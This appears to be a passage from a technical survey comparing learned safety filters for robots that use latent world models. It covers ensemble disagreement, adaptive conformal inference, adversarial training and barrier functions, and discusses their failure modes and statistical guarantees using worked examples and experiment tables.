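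One cause is that networks trained the same way often learn the same thing. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that, in networks that make predictions about linked data, ensemble members that started from different random weights learned nearly the same function. They kept agreeing when the inputs shifted and their errors grew. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that replace engineering simulations, points out that disagreement is measured without comparing an input to the training inputs, so engineers have to test whether it rises on unfamiliar inputs. In long RSSM rollouts, the attractor effect that Berger and colleagues describe can also keep disagreement low.

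The other cause is a change in the world after the recordings. If a floor has since become slippery, the recordings still contain thousands of examples of how the robot used to move on it, and every ensemble member has learned them well. As long as the camera image looks the same, z is unchanged, so the disagreement D(z, a) for the same action is unchanged too. More recordings from the old floor would only strengthen the agreement. Jiménez and colleagues call this distributional uncertainty and list it separately from the variation between training runs, which an ensemble measures.

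### A car on a slippery patch

Cao and Bansal built such a case for *When World Models Lie*. They trained a DreamerV3 world model on 1,500 trajectories of a Dubins car on normal ground, then added a patch where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. At the same steering rate, the car's turning circle is 1.5 times as wide on the patch. So from some positions, the model predicts that the car can still turn away from an obstacle that it would actually hit.

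In the reported drive, the car entered the patch at step 10. UNISafe's disagreement score barely moved and stayed below its threshold until the car hit the obstacle. The researchers also mapped the score across positions and headings and found no noticeable difference between the patch and the ground around it. A lower threshold would not have helped, because it would have flagged normal ground as well.

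The paper reports no collision rates for the car, so the experiment shows that an ensemble can be "confidently wrong" but not how often this happens.

### Comparing predictions with observations

A robot on the patch could notice the change by comparing where it expected to be with where it is. An RSSM already computes both, as the prior and posterior latents. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two to detect that an environment had changed. Cao and Bansal use the plain distance between the predicted latent state ẑ and the inferred one z,

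e_t = ‖z_t − ẑ_t‖

and, instead of only sounding an alarm, they let this gap lower the safety value. At each time step, their filter does the following:

1. It encodes the new camera image, measures the gap e_t and adds it to a list of past gaps.
2. It computes a radius q from that list.
3. It predicts the latent state ẑ to which the proposed action would lead.
4. It searches all latent states within the radius of ẑ for the lowest safety value, V̄.
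5. It allows the action if V̄ is above the filter's threshold, and otherwise hands control to the fallback policy.

For example, suppose V is 0.5 at the predicted state and falls by 0.3 per unit of distance in the steepest direction. With a radius of 0.5, the lowest value is 0.35, and a filter with a threshold of 0.15 allows the action. With a radius of 2 and the same world model and value function, the lowest value is −0.1, and the filter rejects the action.

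The gap rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery patch. The radius grew, V̄ fell, and the fallback policy took over early enough to steer around the obstacle.

The radius has an upper limit, q_max, because latent states far from the prediction may not correspond to any physical situation. Cao and Bansal calibrate this limit on held-out trajectories, with the same two-quantile method that Seo and colleagues use for ε. The filter is most cautious at the start of a run, when there are no past gaps and it uses q_max as the radius.

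### How the radius adapts

Ordinary conformal prediction would fix the radius in advance, even though the ground may change during a drive. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, adjusts the radius after every step.

The user chooses a target miss rate α, where a miss is a step whose gap exceeds the radius. The method also keeps a working rate α_t, and the radius is the quantile of past gaps at level 1 − α_t. After each step, the working rate changes according to

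α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t)

where err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and λ is the step size. Cao and Bansal used α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. Starting from α_t = 0.2, the two possible updates are:

- After a miss, 0.2 + 0.05 × (0.2 − 1) = 0.16, so the next radius is roughly the 84th percentile of past gaps.
- After a hit, 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.21, so the next radius is roughly the 79th percentile.

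One miss lowers the working rate by 0.04, and it takes four hits to raise it by the same amount. The rate therefore stays level only if one step in five is a miss, which is the target. If misses are more frequent, the working rate falls until it reaches zero, at which point the radius is infinite and no gap can exceed it.

Adding up the updates over T steps shows how close the miss rate must come to the target:

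α_{T+1} − α_1 = λ(αT − number of misses)

The working rate can never leave the range from −λ to 1 + λ, so the left side is limited. Dividing by λT shows that the share of misses differs from α by at most

r_T = (max{α, 1 − α} + λ) / (λT)

For 200 steps, r_T is 0.85/10, or 0.085. This result doesn't depend on where the gaps come from, so it still holds if the ground changes mid-run.

The limit q_max weakens the guarantee, because a gap that exceeds q_max now also counts as a miss. If a new trajectory is exchangeable with the calibration trajectories, then with probability at least 1 − α_cal, at most a share α_traj of its gaps exceed q_max. A gap larger than the radius in use must exceed either q or q_max, so the share of misses is at most the sum of the shares that exceed each. Cao and Bansal's theorem therefore bounds the share of misses by α + α_traj + r_T.

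In the simulated arm task, α_traj was 0.1 and α_cal was 0.05. Over 200 steps, the bound is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.085 = 0.385, so with at least 95% probability, the gap exceeds the radius in at most 77 steps (38.5%). On the real arm, α_traj and α_cal were both 0.25, which gives a bound of 53.5% over 200 steps with at least 75% probability.

The bound covers bad predictions, not accidents, and the misses may all fall in the seconds before a crash. It is also weakest in the situation the researchers designed the filter for, because a drive across an unfamiliar slippery patch is not exchangeable with calibration drives on normal ground. If the patch pushed every gap above q_max, q would keep growing, but the filter would still search only up to q_max.

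### ACoFi adapts the threshold

Another filter, ACoFi, applies the same update rule to a different error. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) start from a fixed safety value and adjust the threshold it must meet before the robot may carry out a proposed action. They consider UNISafe potentially too conservative because it keeps the robot out of unfamiliar regions even when these are safe.

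ACoFi first computes Q(z_t, a_t), the predicted safety value of taking action a_t. When the next image arrives, the encoder infers z_{t+1}, and the right-hand side of the safety Bellman equation gives a second estimate, R_t, of the same value.

The error score is max{Q(z_t, a_t) − R_t, 0}, so only overestimates of safety count. If Q was 0.5 and R turns out to be 0.2, the score is 0.3. If R is 0.6, the score is zero. Adaptive conformal inference turns the past scores into a quantile q, and the next proposed action must have a Q-value of at least

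q + γε + (1−γ) l(z)

where ε is now a small safety margin that the user chooses. With γ = 0.98, ε = 0.1 and l(z) = 1, this threshold is 0.118 when q is zero and 0.418 when q is 0.3. An action with a value of 0.4 would pass the first and fail the second.

Huriot and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the proposed actions lead to a learned safety value below ε in at most a fraction α of steps. They call this a soft guarantee. It applies to the learned value and does not prove that the fallback policy is safe.

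The first test used a Dubins car with two obstacles and a DINO-WM world model. The car had trained at a constant speed, but in some tests its speed varied at random between zero and twice the normal value, its steering varied similarly, or both did. The table shows the number of steps per run in which the learned safety value was too low, averaged over 16 runs of about 600 steps each.

| Dynamics | No filter | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
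|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Random speed and steering | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

ACoFi used the fallback policy for 22 to 26 steps per run, compared with 10 to 18 for the fixed threshold, and the car still reached all its goals.

The second test was a harder navigation task from Safety Gymnasium, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps. There were 287 low-value steps without a filter, 140 with a fixed-threshold filter and 36 with ACoFi at α = 0.2. However, the car reached 5.9 goals per run without a filter and only about 1.2 with either filter.

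In both tests, Huriot and colleagues judged safety mainly by the same learned value function the filter uses. If that function wrongly gives a state a high value, the state also counts as safe in the results.

### How a wrong value function can confirm itself

Cao and Bansal tested ACoFi on the slippery patch, where it failed to prevent the collision. Its error score stayed at zero for several steps after the car had sped up, so the threshold did not rise.

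The reason is that Q and R both depend on a value function trained in the wrong world model. Suppose Q is 0.50 and the car moves further than expected, to a place where a car at normal speed could still turn away easily. The value function assigns this place 0.52. With γ close to 1 and a margin of 0.8, R is also about 0.52, so the score is zero. A real car at the higher speed may no longer be able to avoid the obstacle, but Q and R both imply that it can. Cao and Bansal conclude that ACoFi's score measures whether the value function is consistent with itself, so it may not reveal an error in the model.

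ACoFi uses the new observation only through a single number, the safety value V(z_{t+1}). The latent gap uses the whole latent state, so it can be large even when the safety value looks normal. This sensitivity could be a disadvantage if the gap comes from something harmless, such as a new tablecloth, which ACoFi would ignore as long as the safety value stayed the same.

The two papers' results are compatible. Huriot and colleagues randomly varied the speed around its normal value, whereas Cao and Bansal's patch raised it by a constant factor. Random changes may cause sudden drops in the learned value that ACoFi can detect, while a steady change may not, but neither paper tests this explanation.

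### An arm that stalls

Cao and Bansal then compared the filters on a simulated Franka arm that had to pick up a globe and place it on a shelf without toppling a vase. They trained the world model on 3,000 scripted trajectories, of which 1,286 ended in failure. A diffusion policy proposed the actions, and all filters used a threshold of 0.15.

In normal conditions, where the world model made only its usual errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. In one example, LatentSafe intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover, while the new filter intervened earlier and the arm completed the task. The latent state with the lowest value in the search region decoded to an image of the vase toppling.

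They also created mismatches between the model and what the robot observed by changing the world model's time step from 0.1 seconds to 0.2 or 0.05, or by delaying the camera images by up to four steps. Under these shifts, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of all the filters, but it often left the task unfinished. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi.

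UNISafe stalled because the ensemble's disagreement repeatedly crossed the threshold. Each time, the fallback policy took over, but it often moved the arm into other states where disagreement was also high and could not recover. Cao and Bansal suspect that a task with two camera views, many possible movements and frequent contact produces more disagreement than a car on a flat map. In the car task, disagreement was too low to prevent a crash.

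Their own filter does not avoid unfamiliar states as such. It can let the arm back away from the vase, and the task policy resumes once the safety value rises again. But its incompletion rate also rose under the shifts. The researchers attribute this to the diffusion policy, which had never learned to continue after an interruption, and argue that an unfinished task is less serious than a broken vase.

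### Throwing a tomato

On a real Franka arm, the task was to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. A run failed if the tomato landed outside. Cao and Bansal trained the world model on 350 successful and 150 failed trajectories, and then replayed recorded actions under three conditions:

- In the normal condition, the recordings resembled the training data.
- In the forceful throw, a sudden jerk sent the tomato out of the dustpan.
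- In the stale-observation condition, the world model received camera images that were ten steps old, a delay of two thirds of a second.

Each condition had 20 recordings that had originally failed and 20 that had succeeded. With four filters, this makes 480 runs.

In the normal condition, all four filters rescued many of the failed recordings. With the forceful throw, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many. UNISafe did well here because the throw was an unfamiliar action, and ensemble disagreement can detect unfamiliar actions.

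With stale observations, the new filter made twice as many rescues as the best of the others. The delayed images were ordinary images of the task, so the latent states probably still looked familiar to UNISafe's ensemble. In one example run, UNISafe's score stayed below its threshold and ACoFi's stayed low. The latent gap was large throughout and rose sharply near the end, as the dustpan tilted downwards.

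Because these were replays, UNISafe's rescues do not show that it would have completed the task with a policy that responds to interruptions.

The search for the lowest value makes the new filter slower. It took 39.6 milliseconds per step on a high-end graphics card, compared with 17.2 for ACoFi, 17.4 for UNISafe and 18.1 for LatentSafe. At 15 decisions per second, the robot has 66.7 milliseconds per step, so all four are fast enough. At 30 decisions per second, the new filter would be too slow on the same hardware.

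Cao and Bansal trained all the competing filters themselves and used the same safety threshold for each, although UNISafe and ACoFi might have done better with separate tuning. No one appears to have independently replicated these experiments, and neither the UNISafe team nor the ACoFi team appears to have published a reply.

### A warning after the fact

The robot can measure the gap only after it has acted and received the next image. At the car's first time step on the slippery patch, the radius still reflects driving on normal ground. With Cao and Bansal's settings, five misses in a row lower the working rate from 0.2 to zero and widen the search to q_max, which takes a third of a second at 15 decisions per second. That may be soon enough for a tilting dustpan, but it is too late if the arm has already jerked open a bag of Skittles.

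Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive, whereas UNISafe can refuse an unfamiliar action before the robot carries it out. This matters most when a single step can cause an accident. With the purple rectangle that the Dubins car had never entered, the latent gap might stay small until the car was inside, and by then the car would have failed.

A large radius also helps only if the value function assigns low values to states near the predicted one. If nothing in training marked the rectangle as dangerous, the lowest value in the search region might still be high.

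The gap affects when the fallback policy takes over, but not which actions it chooses. On slippery ground, the policy still chooses actions that suit a car moving at the old speed, though an earlier takeover leaves more room for error.

### When the gap misleads

If the encoder drops a hazard, the predicted and inferred latent states may not differ. In the maze with the missing block, the model predicts a clear path and the encoder then infers a clear path from the camera image, so the two states match until the ball hits the block. Mootz and colleagues state that their proposition about shared latent states also covers monitors of model error.

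An RSSM's design can also make the gap too small, because the prior and posterior latents share the deterministic part h and training keeps their random parts close.

The gap can also be large when nothing is wrong with the model. In the tomato run, it spiked when the arm grasped the dustpan and the tomato bounced about, which was hard to predict but not dangerous. Unlike UNISafe's divergence, the gap does not separate chance from ignorance. If a perfect model predicts a Gaussian with 32 independent components, each with a standard deviation of 0.25, the predicted and inferred states are two independent draws from it. They are typically about 0.25 × √64 = 2 apart, which is as large as q_max in the globe task.

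A faulty camera can also produce a large gap, so the size of the gap alone doesn't show whether the prediction or the observation is wrong. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2026) uses the model's surprise to reject unreliable sensor readings, and reports that this helps preserve the performance of driving and navigation agents when sensors are noisy. It treats surprise as evidence against the observation, while Cao and Bansal treat it as evidence against the prediction.

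### Which states are close enough?

Cao and Bansal's search region is a ball containing every latent state within a certain distance of the prediction. But distance in latent space may not match physical plausibility, so a nearby state may be impossible while a likely outcome lies further away.

Seo and Bajcsy tested this with their filter, trained against the worst plausible outcome. They search only outcome distributions that have a small Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's prediction and whose latent states resemble the training data. They tried the filter on two Dubins cars, one whose steering command randomly reversed direction and one with random disturbances to its position. They then removed the training-data requirement, or replaced the divergence with ordinary distance, and compared the results with the exact solution.

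| Search region | Steering reversals: safe states rejected | Steering reversals: unsafe states missed | Position disturbances: safe states rejected | Position disturbances: unsafe states missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both limits | 3.7% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| No limit on unfamiliar states | 38.1% | 0.1% | 75.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary distance | 79.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 25.0% |

When the filter used ordinary distance, it rejected most safe states in one task and missed a quarter of the unsafe states in the other, even though the researchers had calibrated the radius the same way for both tasks. The same shape can therefore be too large for one kind of disturbance and too small for another.

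This is indirect evidence about Cao and Bansal's filter. Seo and Bajcsy used the search region throughout training, where an impossible outcome can affect the values of many earlier states. Cao and Bansal search only once per step, at run time, with an already trained value function. But their filter has no separate check that a state is plausible, and relies on q_max to keep the search close to the prediction.

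Seo and Bajcsy's region has a different weakness, because they fix its size before the robot starts work. They expect it to help only if the real outcome lies inside it. If a car suddenly moves 1.5 times faster than in any recording, the outcome may fall outside the region, and their filter cannot widen it in response.

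## How much useful behaviour can a cautious filter keep?

### The case for letting unfamiliar actions through

Huriot and colleagues object that UNISafe may refuse to act when a situation is unfamiliar but harmless. A purple Skittles bag, a recoloured Jenga block and the empty area beyond the edge of the Dubins car's map were all examples of this. The objection matters most in homes and warehouses, where unfamiliar things are common.

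The recordings alone cannot show which unfamiliar actions are harmless. Two worlds could produce exactly the same recordings, even though an unrecorded push would slide a Jenga block free in one and topple the tower in the other. Training would give the same filter in both worlds, so it would make the same decision about the push and be wrong in one of them. To do better, the filter needs information from outside the recordings, such as a physical model, a person's judgement or new data.

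Whether the filter should allow the push depends on how bad an accident would be compared with an unfinished task. If an accident is 20 times as bad, and refusing the push leaves the task unfinished, allowing it makes sense only when the chance of an accident is below 5%. Ensemble disagreement does not provide this probability, because it indicates that a prediction may be wrong but not what would happen instead.

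One weakness of the reply is that networks often generalise correctly to new inputs, as LatentSafe did with the purple bag, so the recordings carry some information about unrecorded cases. The other is that it relies on refusal being safe, which is untrue if the robot has to act to prevent an accident.

### Finding the way back

A robot can end up in an unfamiliar situation despite the filter, for example if someone bumps its arm. Suppose every available action is then too uncertain. One action retreats, returning the arm to a familiar state with margin 0.8 after a single uncertain step. Another reaches further into unfamiliar states. With UNISafe's flat penalty and κ = 1, both actions have a value of −1, because the safety value depends only on the worst moment of each path. This would be true even if the second action toppled the tower, as long as the fallen tower's margin is no lower than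 −1. The values therefore give the fallback policy no basis for preferring the retreat.

The graded penalty κ(ε − u) ranks uncertain actions, but it can rank them badly. Suppose κ and ε are both 1. If the retreat has an uncertainty of 1.5 on its first step, its value is −0.5, while hovering in place with an uncertainty of 1.3 at every step has a value of −0.3. The fallback policy would then keep the arm hovering indefinitely.

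These examples follow from the equation. A neural network will rarely produce exact ties, but its training may include few examples of returning from OOD states. Seo and Bajcsy end an imagined rollout as soon as it reaches an OOD latent state, which keeps unreliable predictions out of the training data but also excludes any return from that state. The repeated takeovers that stalled UNISafe in Cao and Bansal's simulated arm task are consistent with this problem.

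A reach-avoid value with the familiar region as its target would favour retreating there. However, the predicted return could be a hallucination, like the Dubins car's jump out of the purple rectangle. UNISafe avoids relying on such a prediction by halting and calling a person.

### How small alarm rates add up

A filter that rarely raises a false alarm at any one step may still raise at least one in most runs. If each step has an independent probability p of a false alarm, the chance of completing 200 steps without one is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. At 15 decisions per second, 200 steps take about 13 seconds.

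| Alarm rate per step | Chance of no alarm in 200 steps |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 82% |
| 0.01% | 98% |

Real alarms are not independent, because a strange view or an awkward grasp usually lasts for several steps. An average alarm rate of 1% per step could mean that one run in 100 has an alarm at every step and the other 99 have none. An engineer therefore needs to know the share of runs with an alarm as well as the rate per step.

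Calibration can cover a whole trajectory by scoring each held-out trajectory by its worst step. Seo and colleagues decided against calibrating ensemble disagreement this way because it set the threshold too high, but Seo and Bajcsy use the method to limit an adversary that their filter trains against. At the 1% error level in their Dubins car tests, a new trajectory of the same kind has at least a 99% chance of staying within a calibrated limit at every step.

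A filter can also override a policy often and still let most runs finish. In the block-plucking task, UNISafe overrode more than a third of the DreamerV3 policy's actions but left only 8% of runs unfinished.

### Why a filter becomes too cautious

A stalled robot looks much the same whatever the cause, but at least four different faults can produce it:

- **The threshold is too low.** The filter then rejects ordinary variation as unfamiliar.
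- **The uncertainty measure treats chance as ignorance.** More data will not help.
- **The latent state lacks information.** The filter then has to refuse safe actions along with hazardous ones, which is what the overlap of Mootz and colleagues measures.
- **The task policy cannot resume.** The override itself may be correct, but it leaves the robot somewhere the policy never learned to continue from.

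Raising the threshold makes the filter more permissive in the first three cases, but it corrects only the first fault. In the second and third cases, it also lets more hazards through. In the fourth case, a higher threshold causes fewer interruptions but does not help the policy recover from one.

### An adversary for chance

Seo and Bajcsy's method, LUCID, handles ignorance and chance separately. It keeps UNISafe's ensemble disagreement in the margin function, so the filter still avoids transitions that the model has not learned. For chance, it adds a second network, an adversary that changes the world model's predictions to make them as bad as is plausible. The safety value becomes

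V(z) = min{ l(z), max over a of min over f of E[V(z')] }

where f ranges over the allowed distributions of the next latent state z', and E is the average over that distribution. The robot picks the action, and the adversary then picks the worst allowed distribution.

In the earlier example, an action led to a value of 0.6 nine times in ten and −0.5 otherwise, for an average of 0.49. If the adversary can choose any distribution within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.51 from the model's prediction, it can raise the probability of the bad outcome from 10% to 50%, which lowers the average to 0.05. With a limit of about 2.3, it could make the bad outcome certain.

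The divergence alone does not exclude impossible outcomes, because a Gaussian gives every latent state some probability. The adversary is therefore also penalised for choosing latent states unlike the training data. During training, the adversary shifts the mean and spread of the predicted distribution, or the scores of its categories, to lower the safety value, while the fallback policy learns to raise it.

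On the Dubins car whose steering randomly reversed, LUCID had a failure rate of 3.8%, compared with 11.4% for a filter that averages over outcomes. The share of safe states rejected rose only from 0.6% to 3.7%. With random disturbances to the car's position, the failure rate fell from 21.8% to 2.1%.

Seo and Bajcsy then simulated a robot arm that tilts one block so that a second block slides onto a third. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness varied at random, and the robot could not observe them. Each entry in the table gives the percentages of 2,000 runs that succeeded, failed or were incomplete.

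| Filter | DreamerV3 policy | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 / 54 / 2 | 55 / 42 / 3 |
| Average outcome | 45 / 54 / 1 | 56 / 40 / 4 |
| Worst of several samples | 46 / 50 / 4 | 46 / 48 / 6 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 39 / 48 / 13 | 13 / 19 / 68 |
| Adversary without the training-data limit | 0 / 43 / 57 | 0 / 11 / 89 |
| LUCID | 73 / 19 / 8 | 63 / 24 / 13 |

The robot succeeded more often with LUCID than with the average-outcome filter, even though LUCID is more pessimistic. In the researchers' example runs, the average-outcome filter intervened too late to prevent a failure, while LUCID intervened earlier and its actions stayed safe when the block moved unfavourably, which may explain the difference. When the adversary was not limited by the training data, the model predicted blocks falling in impossible ways, and the robot never completed the task.

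The adversary also helped when the researchers fixed all the physical properties, so that only the limits of the cameras and the model caused uncertainty. The DreamerV3 policy succeeded 81% of the time with LUCID and 60% with the average-outcome filter.

The same adversary can choose among a policy's proposals instead of overriding them. In the fried egg task, a policy proposed eight sequences of 16 actions, and the robot carried out the one with the best result under the adversary's predictions. Success rose from 35% to 70%, with 20 trials per method. Every action still comes from the task policy, so this approach may avoid some of the trouble policies have resuming after an override. However, all eight proposals could be unsafe.

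LUCID needs a world model that predicts an explicit probability distribution, so it does not apply directly to deterministic models. Seo and Bajcsy also note that the adversary cannot recover outcomes that the world model never learned to represent.

### Smaller corrections

LatentSafe and UNISafe either accept an action or replace it completely. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, change the proposed action only as much as necessary. A control barrier function is a score that is positive in a set of safe states and limits how fast the system may approach that set's boundary. Their filter, LatentCBF, uses the learned safety value Q as this score and picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

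Q(z, a) ≥ m + α(Q(z, a_safe) − m)

where a_safe is the fallback action, m a small safety margin, and α a number between 0 and 1. Suppose m = 0.05 and α = 0.85. If the fallback action has a value of 0.6, the chosen action needs at least 0.52. If the fallback action has only 0.1, the requirement drops to 0.09. A switching filter with a threshold of 0.05 would accept an action of value 0.3 in the first situation, whereas LatentCBF would already adjust it. LatentCBF therefore tends to intervene earlier, but with smaller changes.

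This only works if Q distinguishes between similar actions. The usual margin function is a classifier whose output jumps from safe to failed, so many actions have nearly the same value until failure is close. Nakamura and colleagues add a training penalty that keeps the slope of the margin function moderate between safe and failed examples. The penalty needs no extra labels.

They also prove that a smoother margin gives a proportionally smaller bound on how steeply the safety value can change. The proof requires γL < 1, where L is the factor by which the dynamics stretch distances. With γ = 0.9999, L must be below about 1.0001, so the result does not cover a tower about to tip, where small differences in state grow faster than that.

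The researchers also took half of the imagined training trajectories from a task policy. Q usually learns from the fallback policy's actions, which may never include lifting the bag, even though the filter has to judge such actions. Without this change, the robot moved erratically and spilled sweets in 20% of trials in which it carried out a fixed, unsafe lift. But the filter's accuracy may now depend on having a suitable task policy during training.

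In a Dubins car test with two obstacles, the slope penalty reduced the largest one-step jump in the margin from 1.2 to 0.17. With the penalty, LatentCBF's corrections averaged 1.1 in size, 45% smaller than the switching filter's 2.0. Part of that gap exists because the switching filter made larger corrections with the penalty than without it, when they averaged 1.5. The car stayed safe in at least 97% of drives with every filter and in 41% without one.

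The hardware test again used the Skittles bag, with a diffusion policy trained on both safe and unsafe demonstrations. The researchers ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF without the slope penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

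The switching filter prevented every spill but, overall, only replaced spills with stalls. LatentCBF turned most of the spills into successful lifts, though the gain varied greatly with the starting position. LatentCBF succeeded in all 20 trials where the policy always spilled, but where the policy alternated between ways of grasping, LatentCBF succeeded in only eight and stalled in 12. Nakamura and colleagues report that the corrections in this second case sometimes moved the arm into situations outside the policy's own training data.

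LatentCBF has no uncertainty term, so a hallucination can still make a dangerous action look safe. The paper lists uncertainty estimation as future work. Combining LatentCBF with UNISafe would require care, because UNISafe's flat penalty creates the kind of sudden jump that the slope penalty removes. The graded penalty is smoother, but discounting weakens its warning over long distances.

### Shrinking the unknown region

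Unfamiliar actions may be harmless, and the most direct way to find out is to gather more data. UPSi and Dyna-SAuR both keep a robot inside the region where its model's uncertainty is low, collect data there, and retrain the model so that the region can grow.

For each state and action, UPSi divides the variance due to chance by the total variance, which also includes ensemble disagreement. The ratio is 0.8 if chance contributes 4 and disagreement 1, and 0.5 if both contribute 1. UPSi treats a transition as known if this ratio, averaged over the state variables, exceeds a chosen threshold. As new data reduce the disagreement, the ratio approaches 1 and more transitions count as known.

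UPSi also enlarges the region in which a plan may end. It starts with a small set of states that an existing controller can keep safe. After each episode, it adds the states along plans that satisfied every constraint and ended in the old set. The formal argument assumes that the known region never shrinks, but retraining a neural network may not ensure this.

In Frauenknecht and colleagues' tests on the pendulum, cart and drone, the simplified version of UPSi intervened more often than the earlier ensemble-based filter, but its agents earned about as much reward as agents without a filter. When no plan satisfied all the constraints, the filter used a backup controller and soft constraints, which penalize violations instead of forbidding them. Soft constraints still make it possible to rank two bad plans, unlike UNISafe's flat penalty.

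*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Dyna-SAuR) makes permissiveness part of the training objective. Its filter separates allowed from forbidden actions with a flat boundary set by a vector u, and a longer u forbids more actions. If the action is a single number between −1 and 1, a u of 0.25 forbids a quarter of the range and a u of 0.75 forbids three quarters. The filter receives a reward for every step in which the system stays safe and the model's uncertainty stays low, and a penalty proportional to the length of u.

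In each round of training, the filter first learns entirely inside the model. A control policy then learns under the filter's protection, partly in the real environment. Finally, the new data improve the model, and the filter and control policy start again from scratch.

The researchers tested this on a simulated cart with a pole, which had to reach a goal at the limit of its track, far from the initial data. Over ten training runs, Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure per run, at least 100 times fewer than the comparison methods. Its reward rose as the known region expanded. Without the penalty on u, the filter was still safe, but the cart performed worse.

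On a simulated two-legged walker, failures were again at least 100 times less common, but performance stopped improving. The paper attributes the plateau to the difficulty of expanding the known region in a high-dimensional space. A method without a safety mechanism earned more reward on both tasks.

Both methods model the dynamics of known physical states and have no encoder, so their results do not show that the approach would work from camera images. UPSi's tasks have 2, 4 and 12 state variables, and Dyna-SAuR's have 4 and 17. In a latent filter, new data might also change the encoder, and with it the meaning of every latent state. The margin function, ensemble and threshold would then need retraining or recalibration. Berger and colleagues also found that disagreement in an RSSM can stay low while the error grows, so the filter could treat a region as known while the model's predictions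 there are still poor.

### Measuring usefulness

No single number measures how much useful behaviour a filter keeps. Seo and Bajcsy replayed 100 successful human-steered recordings of the block-sliding task, each under 20 settings of mass, friction and bounciness. The last column gives the share of recordings that had no failures in any of the 20 settings.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Incompletion | Never failed |
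|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 47% | 20% | 10% |
| Average outcome | 31% | 40% | 29% | 11% |
| Adversary without the training-data limit | 5% | 6% | 89% | 90% |
| LUCID | 34% | 11% | 55% | 77% |

Of the three filters, LUCID succeeded most often, the average-outcome filter left the fewest runs unfinished, and the third failed least often but almost never let the robot finish. Compared with no filter, LUCID turned failures into unfinished runs and barely changed the number of successes. In the earlier test, where the task policies could respond to an intervention, LUCID also raised success.

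Override rates are also hard to interpret alone. A filter can make 40 tiny corrections that leave the task on course, or a single large one that ends it. If the average correction size covers only the steps that the filter changed, it doesn't show how many steps that was.

The share of safe actions that a filter refuses measures unnecessary caution more directly, but how much those refusals hurt the task depends on whether the policy has alternatives. In the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, even the best filter refused some safe actions, yet the ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter. The refusals would have done far more harm if they had blocked the only action that leads to the goal.

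Comparing filters therefore requires judging how much worse an accident is than an unfinished task. Suppose an unfinished task carries a penalty of 1, an accident a penalty of A, and a success no penalty. With the diffusion policy in the block-sliding task, LUCID's average penalty per run is 0.24A + 0.13. The filter that averages the worst 10% of outcomes has an average penalty of 0.19A + 0.68, which is lower only if an accident is more than 11 times as bad as an unfinished task.

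Switching the robot off incurs a penalty of 1 per run, because every task stays unfinished. This is lower than LUCID's penalty once A exceeds about 3.6, or 4.8 with the DreamerV3 policy. A may be below these thresholds for a fallen toy block, but it could easily be above them for a broken vase.

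## What can be guaranteed when the model is learned?

UNISafe has one statistical guarantee, which is that its detector rarely flags familiar transitions. Seo and colleagues call this a component-level assurance. They state that UNISafe does not provide a system-level assurance, which would limit how often the robot fails.

A detector that caught every unfamiliar transition would not guarantee safety, because the robot's safety also depends on the safety value, which reinforcement learning only approximates. In LatentSafe's first Dubins car test, even the privileged filter, which did not rely on a world model, classified some unsafe states as safe and allowed a few avoidable crashes.

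The world model can also be wrong about familiar transitions. Seo and colleagues warn that a transition can pass the uncertainty check even when its prediction is imprecise or biased, especially in complex or random systems. Near the boundary between safe and unsafe states, a small error can change the sign of the safety value. Seo and colleagues also assume that nothing unexpected disturbs the robot or its cameras.

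### When the filter changes the data

Conformal prediction requires new trajectories to be exchangeable with the calibration trajectories. Seo and colleagues assume that the calibration trajectories come from the same distribution as the training data, which people and policies produced without UNISafe. Once the filter is running, each override takes the robot somewhere the original controller would not have gone, and the next action starts there. The new trajectories therefore follow a different distribution, even with the same robot, table and tower.

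The same problem affects a detector calibrated on recorded hazards. Suppose it misses 1% of hazards in open space and 20% of those close to the tower. If 95% of the recorded hazards were in open space, the detector misses 1.95% overall and meets a 2% limit. If the filtered robot encounters half of its hazards close to the tower, the same detector misses 10.5% of them overall.

Mootz and colleagues come closer to a system-level guarantee in their maze, partly because their backup policy is to brake. Their theorem assumes the ball starts in a state from which braking avoids any contact. If the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes and remains in such a state, so it can leave those states only if the filter accepts a hazardous action. Conformal prediction limits the chance of accepting a hazardous action to 2%. They also checked 2,500 braking runs and found no later contact.

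This guarantee covers one action at a time. If one proposed action in six is a hazard, as in the random recordings, the risk per action is about 0.33%. Over an episode of 60 actions, the risks could add up to 20%, even if the bound held at every step. The bound may not hold, because a planner picks the actions that look best in the world model instead of proposing random ones. Mootz and colleagues leave the extension to planned actions for future work.

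### A margin for the model's error

A different approach is to prove safety inside the latent space and ask when the proof carries over to the real system. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, answer this for barrier functions. Let b(z) be a score that is zero or higher only in safe latent states. The controller must choose actions for which the latent model predicts a next state ẑ' with

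b(ẑ') ≥ (1−α) b(z)

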